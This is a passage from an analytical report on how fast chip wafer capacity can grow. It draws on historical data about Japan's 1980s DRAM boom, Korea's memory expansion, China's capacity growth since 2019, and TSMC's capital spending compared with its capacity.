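| 1985 | 647 | −19% | 2.71 | −19% |
| 1986 | 484 | −25% | 2.87 | +6% |
| 1987 | 293 | −40% | 2.02 | −30% |

The rise of 128% in 1984 is less certain than the other changes because it depends on joining two lists made four years apart. In mid-1984 the nine firms planned to spend $2.5 billion, which would have been a rise of 72%. The later list's figure is about a third higher than that. The gap varies by firm. Sharp's later figure almost matches its plan, while Toshiba's is about 50% above its plan. A change in Dataquest's definition of capital spending alone should have produced a similar gap for all nine firms. Many firms probably raised their budgets during the year. The later list may also use Japanese financial years, which run to the end of March, and so include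 some spending from early 1985.

From 1982 to 1984, the nine firms' spending in yen rose 3.4-fold, or 86% a year. Dataquest's model had forecast a smaller rise in 1984. Its analysts thought the forecast reflected equipment suppliers' inability to deliver everything the Japanese firms had ordered. The later figures suggest that deliveries held the firms back less than the model implied.

### Growth in chips and in bits

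DRAM output also grew very fast, but much of the growth came from putting more bits on each chip. Dataquest's estimates of world shipments for 1982 and 1983 are detailed enough to separate this from growth in the number of chips.

| Generation | Chips in 1982 (million) | Chips in 1983 (million) | Bits in 1982 (billion kilobits) | Bits in 1983 (billion kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
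| 16K | 286.3 | 296.6 | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| 64K | 104.0 | 371.2 | 6.65 | 23.76 |
| 256K | 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Total | 394.9 | 672.0 | 11.26 | 28.95 |

The number of bits rose 2.57-fold, or by 157%. The average chip held 28.5 kilobits in 1982 and 43.1 in 1983, so the growth divides as follows:

$$\frac{28.95}{11.26} = \frac{672.0}{394.9} \times \frac{43.1}{28.5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2.57 \approx 1.70 \times 1.51$$

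The industry shipped 70% more chips, and each chip held 51% more bits on average. For the 64K generation alone, shipments rose by 257%.

The growth in wafers may differ from the 70% rise in chips, because the number of good chips per wafer could also change. A 64K die was larger than a 16K die made with similar technology, so the move to 64K chips raised the number of wafers needed, while better yields and larger wafers lowered it. DRAM makers processed 70% more wafers in 1983 if the average number of good chips per wafer did not change, and 42% more if it rose by 20%.

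Some of those wafers came from other products, because by the first half of 1984 DRAM was so profitable that many memory makers shifted wafer starts to it. They also shifted away from older DRAM, and shipments of 16K chips fell by a third between the last quarter of 1983 and the second quarter of 1984. In 1983, DRAM and static RAM (a faster, more expensive memory) together brought in only about a fifth of Japanese chipmakers' revenue. If they also used a fifth of the wafers, a 70% increase in wafers for memory would have raised Japan's total wafer use by only 14%.

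These are world shipments, and Japanese firms did not account for all the growth. They lost share in 64K chips, the largest DRAM product, at the height of Japan's building boom. Their output of these chips rose from about 48 million in the second quarter of 1983, or about 61% of the world total, to about 108 million a year later, a 2.2-fold increase. American firms tripled their output over the same period, from about 28 million to 84 million, and their share rose from 35% to 42%.

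Part of the reason is that the Japanese firms were already moving to the next generation, the 256K chip, which is consistent with Shin's account. Hitachi and Fujitsu led the start of 256K production, and Japanese companies made about 93% of the 256K chips shipped in 1983. World shipments of 256K chips rose from 80,000 in the second quarter of 1983 to 6.8 million in the second quarter of 1984, an 85-fold increase. Even then, 256K chips were less than 3% of all DRAM chips and about 11% of all DRAM bits.

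A company's nationality also does not always match the location of its fabs. Texas Instruments, an American firm, opened a large amount of wafer capacity at Miho in Japan in late 1983, and NEC started new DRAM production at Roseville in California a few months later. Dataquest counts shipments by company, so it includes Miho's in the American total and Roseville's in the Japanese total.

### How fast wafer capacity grew

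Spending gives a rough idea of how fast Japan's wafer capacity grew. Japanese merchant firms spent $4.0 billion on plant and equipment from 1975 to 1982 and $1.66 billion in 1983. If a dollar always bought the same amount of capacity, the 1983 spending would have added 41% to the capacity bought over the previous eight years.

A dollar bought less capacity each year. Dataquest reported in 1984 that the cost of a facility had risen eightfold in ten years, or 23% a year. If this was entirely a rise in the price of capacity, earlier spending bought much more capacity per dollar, and the estimated addition in 1983 falls to 21%. The same calculation for 1984, using the nine firms' $3.36 billion, gives an addition of 59% with constant costs and 29% with rising costs.

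| Period | Growth in capacity if costs were constant | Growth in capacity if costs rose 23% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 41% | 21% |
| 1984 | 59% | 29% |
| 1981–1984, per year | 47% | 25% |

True costs lie between the two columns. Newer facilities cost more partly because they handled larger wafers and finer patterns, so some of the extra money bought extra output. But both columns leave out fabs built before 1975 and equipment scrapped since, and including these would lower every rate in the table, so 25% a year over the four years seems a better estimate than 47%. That estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, and some of the capacity paid for in 1984 would have started operating only in 1985.

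Capacity growth can be checked against purchases of automatic photoresist equipment. These machines coat wafers with a light-sensitive film and develop the film after exposure, a treatment that nearly every layer of a chip needs. Dataquest called them a bellwether of capacity. Japanese fabs bought $16 million worth in 1981, $20 million in 1982 and $33 million in 1983. The 1983 purchases equalled 63% of the total for the previous three years. The number of machines in use must have grown by less than 63%, because fabs still had older machines and some of the new ones were replacements.

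Wafer capacity probably grew even more slowly, because the more complex chips of the 1980s needed 10–15 passes through this equipment, compared with 7–10 for simpler integrated circuits. The figures exclude machines that Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba built for themselves, so they are too incomplete to calculate a precise rate. But they fit wafer capacity growth of 20–40% in 1983 much better than the 157% growth in world DRAM bits.

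If Japan had a third of world capacity, growth of 29–59% there would have raised the world total by 10–20%, even with no growth elsewhere. American merchant firms were also expanding, and Dataquest expected their spending to rise by 85% in 1984. World capacity may therefore have grown faster in 1984 or 1985 than 15.7%, the fastest twelve-month growth that SICAS recorded.

However, Japan's growth rate is a poor guide to what the whole world can sustain, because some of the growth came from gaining market share, which the world industry as a whole cannot do. Japan had a quarter of world chip sales in 1980 and ranked first in 1986. Even a single country can grow this way only until it holds most of the market.

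### The slump of 1985

Demand weakened before the new capacity was fully used. Personal computer makers had ordered chips based on expected market shares that added up to much more than 100%, and by late 1984 they were cutting orders and using up their stocks. In September 1984, new orders to American chipmakers were 84% of their shipments. A 64K chip sold for about $3.75 in the United States in the first half of 1984, and Dataquest expected the price to fall to around $2.00 by the end of 1985.

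In December 1985, Dataquest (1985) put capacity utilisation below 60% for the industry as a whole, not just Japan. Japanese firms had built much of the new capacity. Semiconductor employment fell by an average of 5% in Japan during the year and by 14.2% in the United States.

The nine Japanese firms' investment, measured in yen, fell in each of the three years after its 1984 peak. In 1987 it was 63% below that peak and lower than in 1983. Shin, citing Hobday, writes instead that Japanese firms kept investment steady in the recession of 1985–1986 while American firms held back. The exchange rate may explain the disagreement. The yen rose from about 239 to the dollar in 1985 to 169 in 1986, so spending that fell by 25% in yen rose by 6% in dollars. The yen figures are the better measure of how much the firms built, because they built mainly in Japan and paid their construction costs in yen.

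The size of each company's cuts is uncertain. *Riding the Semiconductor Wave into Japan* shows Toshiba's spending falling from 85 billion yen in 1986 to 70 billion in 1987. Toshiba itself described a fall from 53 billion to 30 billion, according to *Japanese rein in chip output*, a news report from December 1987. Both sources show a decline, but estimates for a single firm can differ by a factor of two.

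The slump also turned a long-running commercial rivalry into a trade dispute. Japanese shipments of memory chips to the United States had doubled in 1983, to about $350 million, according to Creative Computing (1984). In 1985 American chipmakers filed complaints that Japanese firms were selling chips at unfairly low prices. In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement to prevent such dumping and open Japan's market to foreign chips.

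Demand for memory soon recovered, but the building boom did not resume immediately. In June 1988, Dataquest expected shortages of 256K and 1M chips to last through the year and described Japanese suppliers as cautious. It put the nine firms' 1988 spending at 414 billion yen, 41% more than in 1987 but only about half of what they had spent in 1984.

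## Korea's DRAM expansion and China's expansion since 2019

Korea and China both built chip industries that grew faster than the world's, Korea in DRAM from 1984 and China in almost every older kind of chip. Korea's percentage growth was higher, probably 20–40% a year around 1990, but it started with only a few percent of world capacity. China's capacity grew by about 15–16% a year in the five years to 2023, starting from about an eighth of the world total, so its expansion was larger relative to world capacity. How much either case shows about the maximum growth rate for the whole world depends on whether the new fabs added to world supply or replaced fabs that rivals would otherwise have built.

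### Korea's start in memory chips

Foreign companies had run chip assembly plants in Korea since the mid-1960s, but they imported all the equipment and materials and exported all the output. In the early 1980s the chaebols, Korea's family-controlled business groups, decided to make chips themselves and chose DRAM, as Japanese firms had. Samsung developed a 64K chip in 1983, and Korea's first commercial DRAM followed in 1984, when Japanese firms were already moving to the 256K. Moon writes in *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle* that fab construction took six months instead of the usual two to three years, not counting the time to reach full output.

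The Korean government doubted the plan. Shin recounts that a state research institute argued that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, income per head above $10,000 and a home market for more than half its output. In East Asia, only Japan met those conditions. Samsung went ahead anyway, and Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) followed. Even in 1989, Korea exported about 90% of the chips it made.

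The chaebols paid for the fabs largely out of their other businesses, and in the 1980s they invested more than half of what they earned from chips. By 1989, Korea accounted for 20% of investment in the world's chip industry. Samsung's chip division spent an average of 39.8% of its revenue on plant and equipment from 1987 to 1992, about twice the industry average of 20.5%. The table gives Shin's estimates of investment in DRAM alone, with the Japanese averages calculated from the ratios he reports.

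| Period | Samsung, DRAM investment per year | Average of Toshiba, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1991 | $396 million | about $141 million |
| 1993–2000 | $1,134 million | about $241 million |

Korean firms were also lucky that the 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan effectively put a floor under DRAM prices. The price of a 256K chip normally fell every year, but for the next three years it rose slightly. Japanese firms made an estimated $3–4 billion in extra profit, and the Korean entrants earned enough to recover their early investment and keep building.

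In 1989 Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of its raw materials. Japan, by contrast, had cut the imported share of its equipment from 70–80% in 1976 to about 50% in 1980. Importing let Korea expand without first building an equipment industry, which would have taken years. The world as a whole can't do this, because if every country tries to expand at once, they all depend on the same toolmakers, which have to expand first.

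### The bet on 200 mm wafers

In the late 1980s, DRAM makers had to decide when to switch from 150 mm to 200 mm wafers. Only IBM had switched all its production. Samsung's managers had seen Japanese firms gain from moving early to a larger wafer a decade before, and they decided to switch early too.

| Change of wafer size | Investment per wafer, market price | Investment per wafer, paid by Samsung | Output per wafer |
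|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mm to 200 mm | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 200 mm to 300 mm | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |

The ratios come from Samsung's data, which Shin published. At market prices, a dollar spent on 200 mm equipment bought 29% more output than one spent on 150 mm equipment (1.8 ÷ 1.4 = 1.29). Samsung's dollar bought 50% more because the company bought during a recession, when suppliers offered large discounts to buyers willing to try their new machines. Growth in spending therefore understates the growth in Samsung's capacity during the changeover.

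Samsung took another risk in how it built its memory cells. Chips had become so dense that the cells no longer fitted on a flat surface. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest DRAM makers, dug trenches into the silicon, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked the cells upward. The trench method gave poor yields, and Toshiba and NEC had to switch methods partway through development, which delayed their 4M chips.

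Samsung caught up with its rivals within a decade. In *Samsung Unveils New Chip*, a news report from August 1994, a Samsung manager said the company had been about five years behind them with the 64K chip, two years behind with the 1M and six months behind with the 4M. In 1991 Samsung became the first company to mass-produce the 16M. It took the lead in DRAM in 1992, when its 200 mm lines began production, and in all memory chips in 1993. Korea did not overtake Japan in memory until 1999.

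### The boom of 1993–1996 and the price collapse

DRAM was in short supply from the second half of 1992. According to Dataquest's *Memories Worldwide*, Japanese suppliers did not raise their capital spending until the last quarter of 1993. Samsung was already spending heavily. The Moscow Times' *Samsung Unveils New Chip* (1994) reports that Samsung planned to invest $1.6 billion in production facilities in 1994, 78% more than in 1993, which puts the 1993 figure at about $900 million. Samsung expected chip sales to rise by only 26%, from $3.4 billion to $4.3 billion.

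Samsung had facilities for 2 million 16M chips and planned to open another plant of the same size later in 1994, which would double its capacity for that product within the year. The report gives no period for the 2 million, but it is probably a month, because a yearly figure would be far too small for a company that supplied about 20% of the world's memory chips at the time. If so, each plant could make about 34 trillion bits a month, 5–6% of the roughly 600 trillion that the whole industry was making in 4M and 16M chips at the end of 1994.

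Much of the industry's new equipment could make either 4-megabit (4M) or 16-megabit (16M) DRAM chips. Dataquest called production lines with this equipment "convertible" and estimated that switching one from 4M to 16M chips would double or triple its output of bits with hardly any new equipment. At the end of 1994, world output would have been about 550 trillion bits a month if every convertible line had made 4M chips, and almost 800 trillion if every one had made 16M chips. Actual output was 600 trillion, so the industry could have made about a third more bits without starting any extra wafers.

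Manufacturers held back because most PC makers needed a version of the 16M chip that handled 16 bits at a time, and it was about 18 months late. Until it arrived, PC makers used four 4M chips in place of each 16M chip. Dataquest expected PC shipments to rise by 19% in 1995 and the average minimum memory in a new PC to rise from 4 to 6 megabytes. Together these would raise PC makers' basic need for DRAM by 79%, and no fab-building programme described so far increased wafer capacity at close to that rate.

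In March 1995, Dataquest forecast that the shortage would shrink from nearly 20% of demand in 1994 to less than 5% in 1996, and that prices would not fall dramatically. It knew that other forecasters expected a plunge, and DRAM prices did collapse in 1996. The predicted shortage was so small that a slight error in forecasting either supply or demand was enough to produce a surplus, and the convertible lines could increase supply very quickly once the right 16M chip was ready.

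Investment across the industry also peaked in 1996, according to Shin, so companies were still adding equipment as prices fell. Samsung had raised its investment most in 1994 and 1995, and began raising it again in 1998, while its competitors were cutting theirs.

### How fast Korean capacity grew

There is no good data series for Korea's wafer capacity in these years, so its growth has to be estimated from spending. Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM from 1988 to 1991 and planned to spend $1.6 billion on all production facilities in 1994. Measured from the middle of the 1988–1991 period, that is growth of about 36% a year over four and a half years. The rate for DRAM alone was probably lower, because the 1994 plan may have included other products. By comparison, Japanese spending grew 42% a year from 1976 to 1983.

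The $1.6 billion Samsung planned to spend in 1994 would have added about 50% to its DRAM investment from 1988 to 1993. Samsung invested $1.58 billion from 1988 to 1991. The estimate assumes it then spent about $650 million in 1992, a guess halfway between the 1991 and 1993 figures, and $900 million in 1993. Including plants built before 1988 would lower the rate, so 50% is a high estimate for one company in one year.

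For the country as a whole, a simple relation links an entrant's growth to its size:

$$g_{\text{entrant}} = g_{\text{world}} \times \frac{\text{entrant's share of the capacity added}}{\text{entrant's share of existing capacity}}$$

If Korea's 20% share of world investment bought 20% of the capacity added, and Korea started with 5% of existing capacity, its capacity initially grew four times as fast as the world's. That multiple falls each year as Korea's share of capacity rises. The table shows the five-year average, assuming Korea kept adding 20% of the world's new capacity.

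| Korea's share of world capacity in 1989 | Growth per year if world capacity grew 6% a year | Growth per year if world capacity grew 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 28% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |

Korea's share in 1989 was probably at the low end of this range because it made little besides DRAM. Its 200 mm equipment also produced more output per dollar than older equipment. About 30% a year is therefore a reasonable central estimate for 1989–1994, with anything from 20% to 40% plausible. The range is wide mostly because Korea's starting share is unknown. If Korea had already held 10% of world capacity, the same fabs would have produced growth of only 11–17% a year.

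### China's capacity since 2019

China's recent growth is much better documented, although the series changes partway through. Dieseldorff, an analyst at SEMI, gives growth rates for integrated circuits in 2019–2021, while SEMI's later releases cover all chips, including discretes. The table's 2022 level is calculated from the 2023 level and growth rate.

| Year | Growth in China's capacity | Capacity (million wafers a month, 200 mm equivalents) | Chips covered |
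|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | – | Integrated circuits |
| 2020 | 21% | – | Integrated circuits |
| 2021 | at least 17% (forecast) | – | Integrated circuits |
| 2022 | – | about 6.8 | All |
| 2023 | 12% | 7.6 | All |
| 2024 | 15% (forecast) | 8.85 | All |
| 2025 | 14% (forecast) | 10.1 | All |

China's capacity grew by 15–16% a year over the five years to the end of 2023, assuming it grew by 12–17% in 2022, for which data are missing. The world industry reached that rate for only one or two years in the boom of 2004–2008. China's growth in 2020, its best single year, was well above the world industry's growth in any year of the world series.

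The 2024 and 2025 figures are forecasts that SEMI (2024) published in June 2024. Six months earlier, SEMI had forecast 13% growth for 2024. SEMI's latest forecast, from the third quarter of 2026, is that China will keep the largest installed capacity of any country through 2027.

China's share of world capacity gives another estimate of its growth rate. Lily Feng, the president of SEMI China, puts that share at 20% in 2020 and expects 32% by 2030, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026). The June 2024 forecasts imply a share of 30% in 2025. A rise from 20% to 30% in five years means that China's capacity grew 8.4% a year relative to the world's. Since world capacity grew about 7% a year, China's grew about 16% a year, close to the estimate from the yearly rates.

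IC Insights gives China lower shares of world capacity: 14% at the end of 2019, according to Semiconductor Digest, and 15.3% a year later, according to SemiMedia. If China's capacity grew by 21% in 2020, as SEMI reports, these shares imply that world capacity grew by more than 10%. If world capacity grew by 5–8%, they imply that China's grew by 15–18%. SEMI's 21% may therefore partly reflect which fabs it counted, so the five-year average is safer to use.

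Growth looks steady over a longer period. *China Wafer Production Capacity Growth Fastest in World* (Design & Reuse, 2019) gives SEMI's figure for 2015 as 2.3 million wafers a month. To reach 10.1 million in 2025, capacity must have grown by an average of 16% a year. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's output of integrated circuits rose from 108.72 billion in 2015 to 484.28 billion in 2025, which also averages 16% a year. Chip counts are a crude measure, and the two capacity figures may not cover the same fabs, but the similar growth rates suggest that most of the reported capacity is real.

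China's additions are also large in absolute terms. SEMI forecast that China would add 1.25 million wafers a month of capacity in 2025. All the companies in the SICAS statistics together added about 1.22 million in the year to early 2008, near the end of the fastest world boom in that series.

China's capacity growth is likely to slow. If its share of world capacity rises from 30% in 2025 to 32% in 2030, as Feng projects, its capacity will grow 1.3% a year faster than the world's. With world growth of 6% a year, China's capacity would grow 7.4% a year, half its rate over the past decade.

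### SMIC, CXMT and YMTC

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has about a tenth of the country's capacity. Its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) states that its capacity passed 1 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in 2025. Utilisation rose by 8 percentage points to 93.5%. Depreciation and amortisation, mainly the yearly charge for ageing plant and equipment, rose by 18%, so the company had added equipment quickly. The charge is a loose guide to capacity because newer tools cost more per wafer.

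SMIC's capacity rose from 1.0965 million wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.1168 million in the third, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That is growth of 1.9% in a quarter, or 7.6% a year if it continues. The third-quarter figure is less than 12% above one million, a level SMIC had already passed in 2025. Wafer sales grew faster, by 21.4% from a year earlier, but utilisation had reached 97.3%, so SMIC can't get much more output from its existing lines.

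SMIC's yearly capacity additions have changed less than its total capacity. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2020, SMIC (2021) planned to add 10,000 wafers a month on 300 mm lines and at least 45,000 on 200 mm lines during 2021, or at least 67,500 in 200 mm equivalents. At the latest quarter's pace, it would add about 81,000 in a year. SMIC's capacity now exceeds a million wafers a month, so an addition of that size no longer produces a high growth rate.

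China's two main memory makers are Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes 3D NAND flash, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM. Dieseldorff expected Chinese-owned memory capacity, mostly theirs, to grow from "basically zero" to 300,000 wafers a month between 2019 and the end of 2021. That is an increase of about 100,000 wafers a month each year, a more useful measure than percentage growth when the starting point is near zero. If the 300,000 figure is in 200 mm equivalents, like SEMI's other totals, it equals about 133,000 actual 300 mm wafers a month, or roughly three large fabs. On that basis, it is also 4% of the 7.4 million wafers a month of DRAM and 3D NAND capacity that SEMI counted worldwide in 2023.

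Foreign companies built much of the memory capacity in China in the same period. Dieseldorff expected all memory capacity in China to rise by 95% in the three years, to about 1.5 million wafers a month, an increase of about 730,000. YMTC, CXMT and other Chinese-owned firms would account for about 40% of that, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel for most of the rest. Chinese-owned companies held 57% of the capacity in China for all integrated circuits, down from 60% in 2012.

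### State money, older processes and export controls

Korea's chaebols took the early risk themselves, whereas in China the state carries much more of it. SMIC recorded $223 million of government funding in 2025, equal to 2.4% of its revenue but about a fifth of its pre-tax profit. Besides grants, the state buys stakes in chip companies through a national investment fund, now in its third phase.

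Such support lets companies expand before they make money. Wang (2026) reports in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* that CanSemi, a contract chipmaker in Guangzhou, plans to raise capital on the stock market despite persistent losses and negative gross margins, which mean its chips sell for less than they cost to make. An ordinary investor would normally want that fixed before paying for more fabs. Samsung's chip business had a richer parent in the 1980s, but capacity grew fast in both countries because backers could wait years for a return.

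American export controls have pushed China towards building capacity for mature technology. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chipmaking tools to Chinese companies, and in March 2023 SEMI expected the Chinese government to keep directing its money into mature technology as a result. SMIC's 2021 plan already fitted this pattern, since all the 300 mm capacity it planned to add was for older processes. The United States had by then put SMIC on the Entity List, a register of companies that American firms need a licence to supply. By 2026 China had 37% of world capacity for chips at 22–40 nm, a share that Feng expects to reach 42% by 2028, according to The Financial Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* (2026).

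The controls have not obviously slowed growth in wafer capacity. SEMI argued in 2024 that Chinese companies were investing heavily partly to soften the effect of the controls. If so, the controls increased wafer capacity while keeping that growth away from the leading edge. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, similarly reports that Chinese contract chipmakers ran at full capacity and made money on mature chips in the first half of 2026, but still lag in lithography, high-end measuring tools and leading-edge production.

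China also depends less on imported tools than Korea did. Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35% of the tools installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). Their share of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment is lower, at about 23%, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), which attributes the shift toward domestic tools to export controls and a worldwide tool shortage. Domestic toolmakers give China a source of supply that Korea lacked, and their output adds to the number of tools the world can install.

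### Why a lower growth rate can add more capacity

An entrant's contribution to world capacity growth is roughly its share of world capacity multiplied by its own growth rate. The table compares Korea and China using this product. Korea's share is an assumed value from the range above, and China's share at the end of 2018 is an estimate based on IC Insights' figure for 2019.

| Case | Share of world capacity at the start | Growth per year | Percentage points added to world growth in the first year |
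|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1989–1994 | about 5% | about 28% | 1.4 |
| China, end of 2018 to end of 2023 | about 13% | 15–16% | 2.0 |
| China, 2023–2025 (partly forecast) | 26% | 15% | 3.9 |

Korea's capacity grew almost twice as fast as China's but contributed only about a third as much to world growth as China's did after 2023. China's growth rate hardly changed between the two periods, but its contribution nearly doubled because its share of world capacity had doubled.

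Growth at that rate also has an arithmetic limit. If China's capacity grows by 14% a year and the world's by 6%, China's share of added capacity must be 2.3 times its share of existing capacity. Once China held 43% of world capacity, it would account for all the additions, leaving no room for growth elsewhere. Starting from 30% in 2025, China would reach that share in about five years. After that, either world capacity would have to grow faster or China's would have to grow more slowly.

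### Did the new fabs add to world supply?

Capacity outside China kept growing during China's expansion, according to SEMI's figures, so the expansion probably did not mostly displace capacity elsewhere. Displacement matters because a new fab adds nothing to the world total if it leads a rival to cancel a similar fab or close an old one.

| Region | 2023 (million wafers a month) | 2025 forecast | Added | Growth per year |
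|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.6 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 15% |
| Taiwan | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 4% |
| South Korea | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Japan | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 1% |
| All others | 7.1 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| World | 29.6 | 33.7 | 4.1 | 7% |

China accounts for about 60% of the increase, and the rest of the world still grows by 3.6% a year. IC Insights measured world growth of 5.1% a year from 2014 to 2019, before China's expansion sped up. China had roughly an eighth of the total then and grew by 12% a year, so the rest of the world grew by about 4.1%. If the rest of the world had kept growing at 4.1% after 2023, it would have had about 0.24 million more wafers a month of capacity by 2025, a tenth of what China added.

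By this estimate, about nine tenths of China's new capacity added to the world total, and the other tenth displaced capacity that other countries would have built. The estimate is rough because it mixes two data series and assumes that other countries would otherwise have grown at their old rate. They might have grown faster, since the 2021 chip shortage gave companies everywhere a reason to build and governments in the United States, Europe and Japan were subsidizing construction, though some of that building was itself a response to China. Displacement could well have been two or three tenths of China's new capacity, but it would have to be much larger still to offset most of the 2.5 million wafers a month that China added.

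When Samsung or TSMC expands in China, it may be building a fab that it would otherwise have built elsewhere. Foreign companies had 43% of China's integrated circuit capacity in 2021, so part of China's growth in 2019–2021 may have moved capacity between countries without raising the world total. Chinese-owned foundries and memory makers are a clearer case of entry.

The clearest sign of displacement is in 200 mm wafers. TSMC and Samsung announced in February 2026 that they would shrink or close some of their 200 mm lines, and many of the orders went to Chinese fabs, according to 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Chinese companies are set to have 22% of the world's 200 mm capacity in 2026, or 1.7 million of 7.7 million wafers a month. But TSMC and Samsung chose to cut back so they could concentrate on more profitable 300 mm production, although years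 of low-priced Chinese competition may have made that choice easier.

Sales are easier to displace than capacity. China provided 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) describes Chinese customers replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. A foreign foundry that loses such an order still has its fab, and while chips are scarce it can sell the wafers to someone else. In a slump, the loss could lead it to close a line. SMIC's own utilisation was only about 85% in 2024, so some of the new capacity was not yet producing that year. We will therefore have to wait for the next downturn to see whether China's additions displace capacity elsewhere.

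During the DRAM shortage of 1992–1995, Korea's output met demand that would otherwise have gone unmet. Japanese firms kept building too. The four largest Japanese DRAM makers invested about 70% more a year in dollars in 1993–2000 than in 1988–1991, while Samsung's investment nearly tripled. Korean firms displaced Japanese ones later, after the shortage had given way to a glut. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses in 2000 to form Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's memory business in 2003 and became part of Micron in 2013. Korea also lost a competitor when Hyundai and LG combined their chip businesses to form what is now SK Hynix.

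Both expansions raised world capacity, and China has added more than any other country since 2019. But most of China's new capacity is at older nodes, which can't make the processors that AI data centres use. In 2024, SEMI forecast that world capacity for advanced logic at 5 nm and below would grow by 13% that year and 17% in 2025, led by Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

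## TSMC's spending surges and the capacity they bought

TSMC publishes both its yearly capital spending and its total wafer capacity, so the growth of the two can be compared. From 2020 to 2025, yearly spending rose 2.4-fold, while capacity rose by about a third, or 6% a year. Capacity had grown much faster around 2010, when yearly spending was a seventh of its 2025 level. The highest growth rate in the company's figures is 21–25%, from the last quarter of 2009 to the last quarter of 2010, a year in which TSMC spent less than $6 billion.

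### Spending and capacity since 2009

TSMC's older reports give capacity in 200 mm equivalents, so the table divides those figures by 2.25 to match the newer reports. TSMC's *20F 2019*, a yearly filing for American investors, gives capacity for 2018 and 2019, and its filing for 2023 gives spending for 2021–2023. From 2021, the company's annual reports give growth rates but only broad ranges for total capacity, such as 13–14 million wafers. The table applies those rates to the 13.0 million of 2020, then adds the 0.9 million wafers TSMC reports for 2024 and the 0.5 million it reports for 2025. Where TSMC gives spending only in Taiwan dollars, the table converts it at the year's average exchange rate.

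| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change | Capacity (million wafers a year, 300 mm equivalents) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | – | 4.4 | – |
| 2010 | 5.9 | – | 5.0 | 14% |
| 2011, plan | 7.8 | +31% | 6.0 | 20% |
| 2018 | 10.5 | – | 12.0 | – |
| 2019 | 14.9 | +42% | 12.3 | 2% |
| 2020 | 17.2 | +16% | 13.0 | 6% |
| 2021 | 30.0 | +74% | 13.9 | 7% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | +21% | 15.2 | 9% |
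| 2023 | 30.4 | −16% | 16.1 | 6% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | −2% | 17.0 | 6% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | +37% | 17.5 | 3% |
| 2026, plan | 60–64 | +47–56% | 17.5 | 0% |

TSMC's capacity grew faster when its spending grew more slowly. From 2010 to 2018, spending rose by about 7% a year and capacity by 11.5%. From 2018 to 2025, spending rose by 21% a year and capacity by only 5.5%. The 11.5% rate is unusually high for a large company over eight years, and is about twice the growth rate of world capacity in that decade.

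### The surge of 2010–2011

TSMC used about 78% of its capacity in 2009. It shipped 7.74 million wafers, in 200 mm equivalents, and Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's results call, puts capacity that year at 9.95 million. Demand then recovered so quickly that sales grew by about 42% in 2010, according to Tech Monitor. That December, Morris Chang, the company's founder and chairman, said TSMC had been unable to meet all of its customers' demand despite its efforts to spend and hire, the Taipei Times reported.

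Nearly all the building was for 300 mm wafers. Capacity for these rose by 37%, from 1.84 million to 2.52 million a year, while total capacity rose by 14%. The added 300 mm capacity is equivalent to 1.53 million 200 mm wafers a year, but the total rose by only 1.35 million, so capacity for smaller wafers must have fallen by about 3%. TSMC had warned investors at the start of the year that moving 200 mm lines to newer nodes would reduce those lines' capacity.

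The yearly figures understate how fast TSMC was adding equipment because they average over all four quarters. In the last quarter of 2009, TSMC had capacity for 2.53 million wafers (200 mm equivalents). A year later it had about 3.1 million, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2010 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Allowing for rounding, capacity grew 21–25% in twelve months.

TSMC planned to spend $7.8 billion in 2011 and raise total capacity by 20%, the Taipei Times reported. Its monthly 300 mm capacity was to rise by 30%, from 240,000 wafers to 312,000, according to Cheng and Hwang's *TSMC monthly 12-inch capacity to hike 37% in 2010, 30% in 2011*.

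At the rate of late 2010, TSMC's capacity for a full year was 12.4 million wafers, 10% more than in 2010, so TSMC already had about half of the planned 20% increase in place on 1 January. Because it expected no growth in the first quarter, it had to add about 6% in each remaining quarter to reach 20% for the year, compared with 4% in the last quarter of 2010.

Later totals do not show whether TSMC achieved the 20% growth it planned for 2011. The average of 11.5% a year to 2018 is consistent with growth of either 20% or 10% that year. In recent years, TSMC's results have differed from its plans by up to three percentage points. Its annual report for 2020 planned 4% growth for 2021, and it achieved 7%. It also planned 4% for 2025 and achieved 3%. The 20% is therefore best treated as a plan. The growth rates that TSMC reported as achieved are 14% between yearly totals and 21–25% from one year's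 end to the next.

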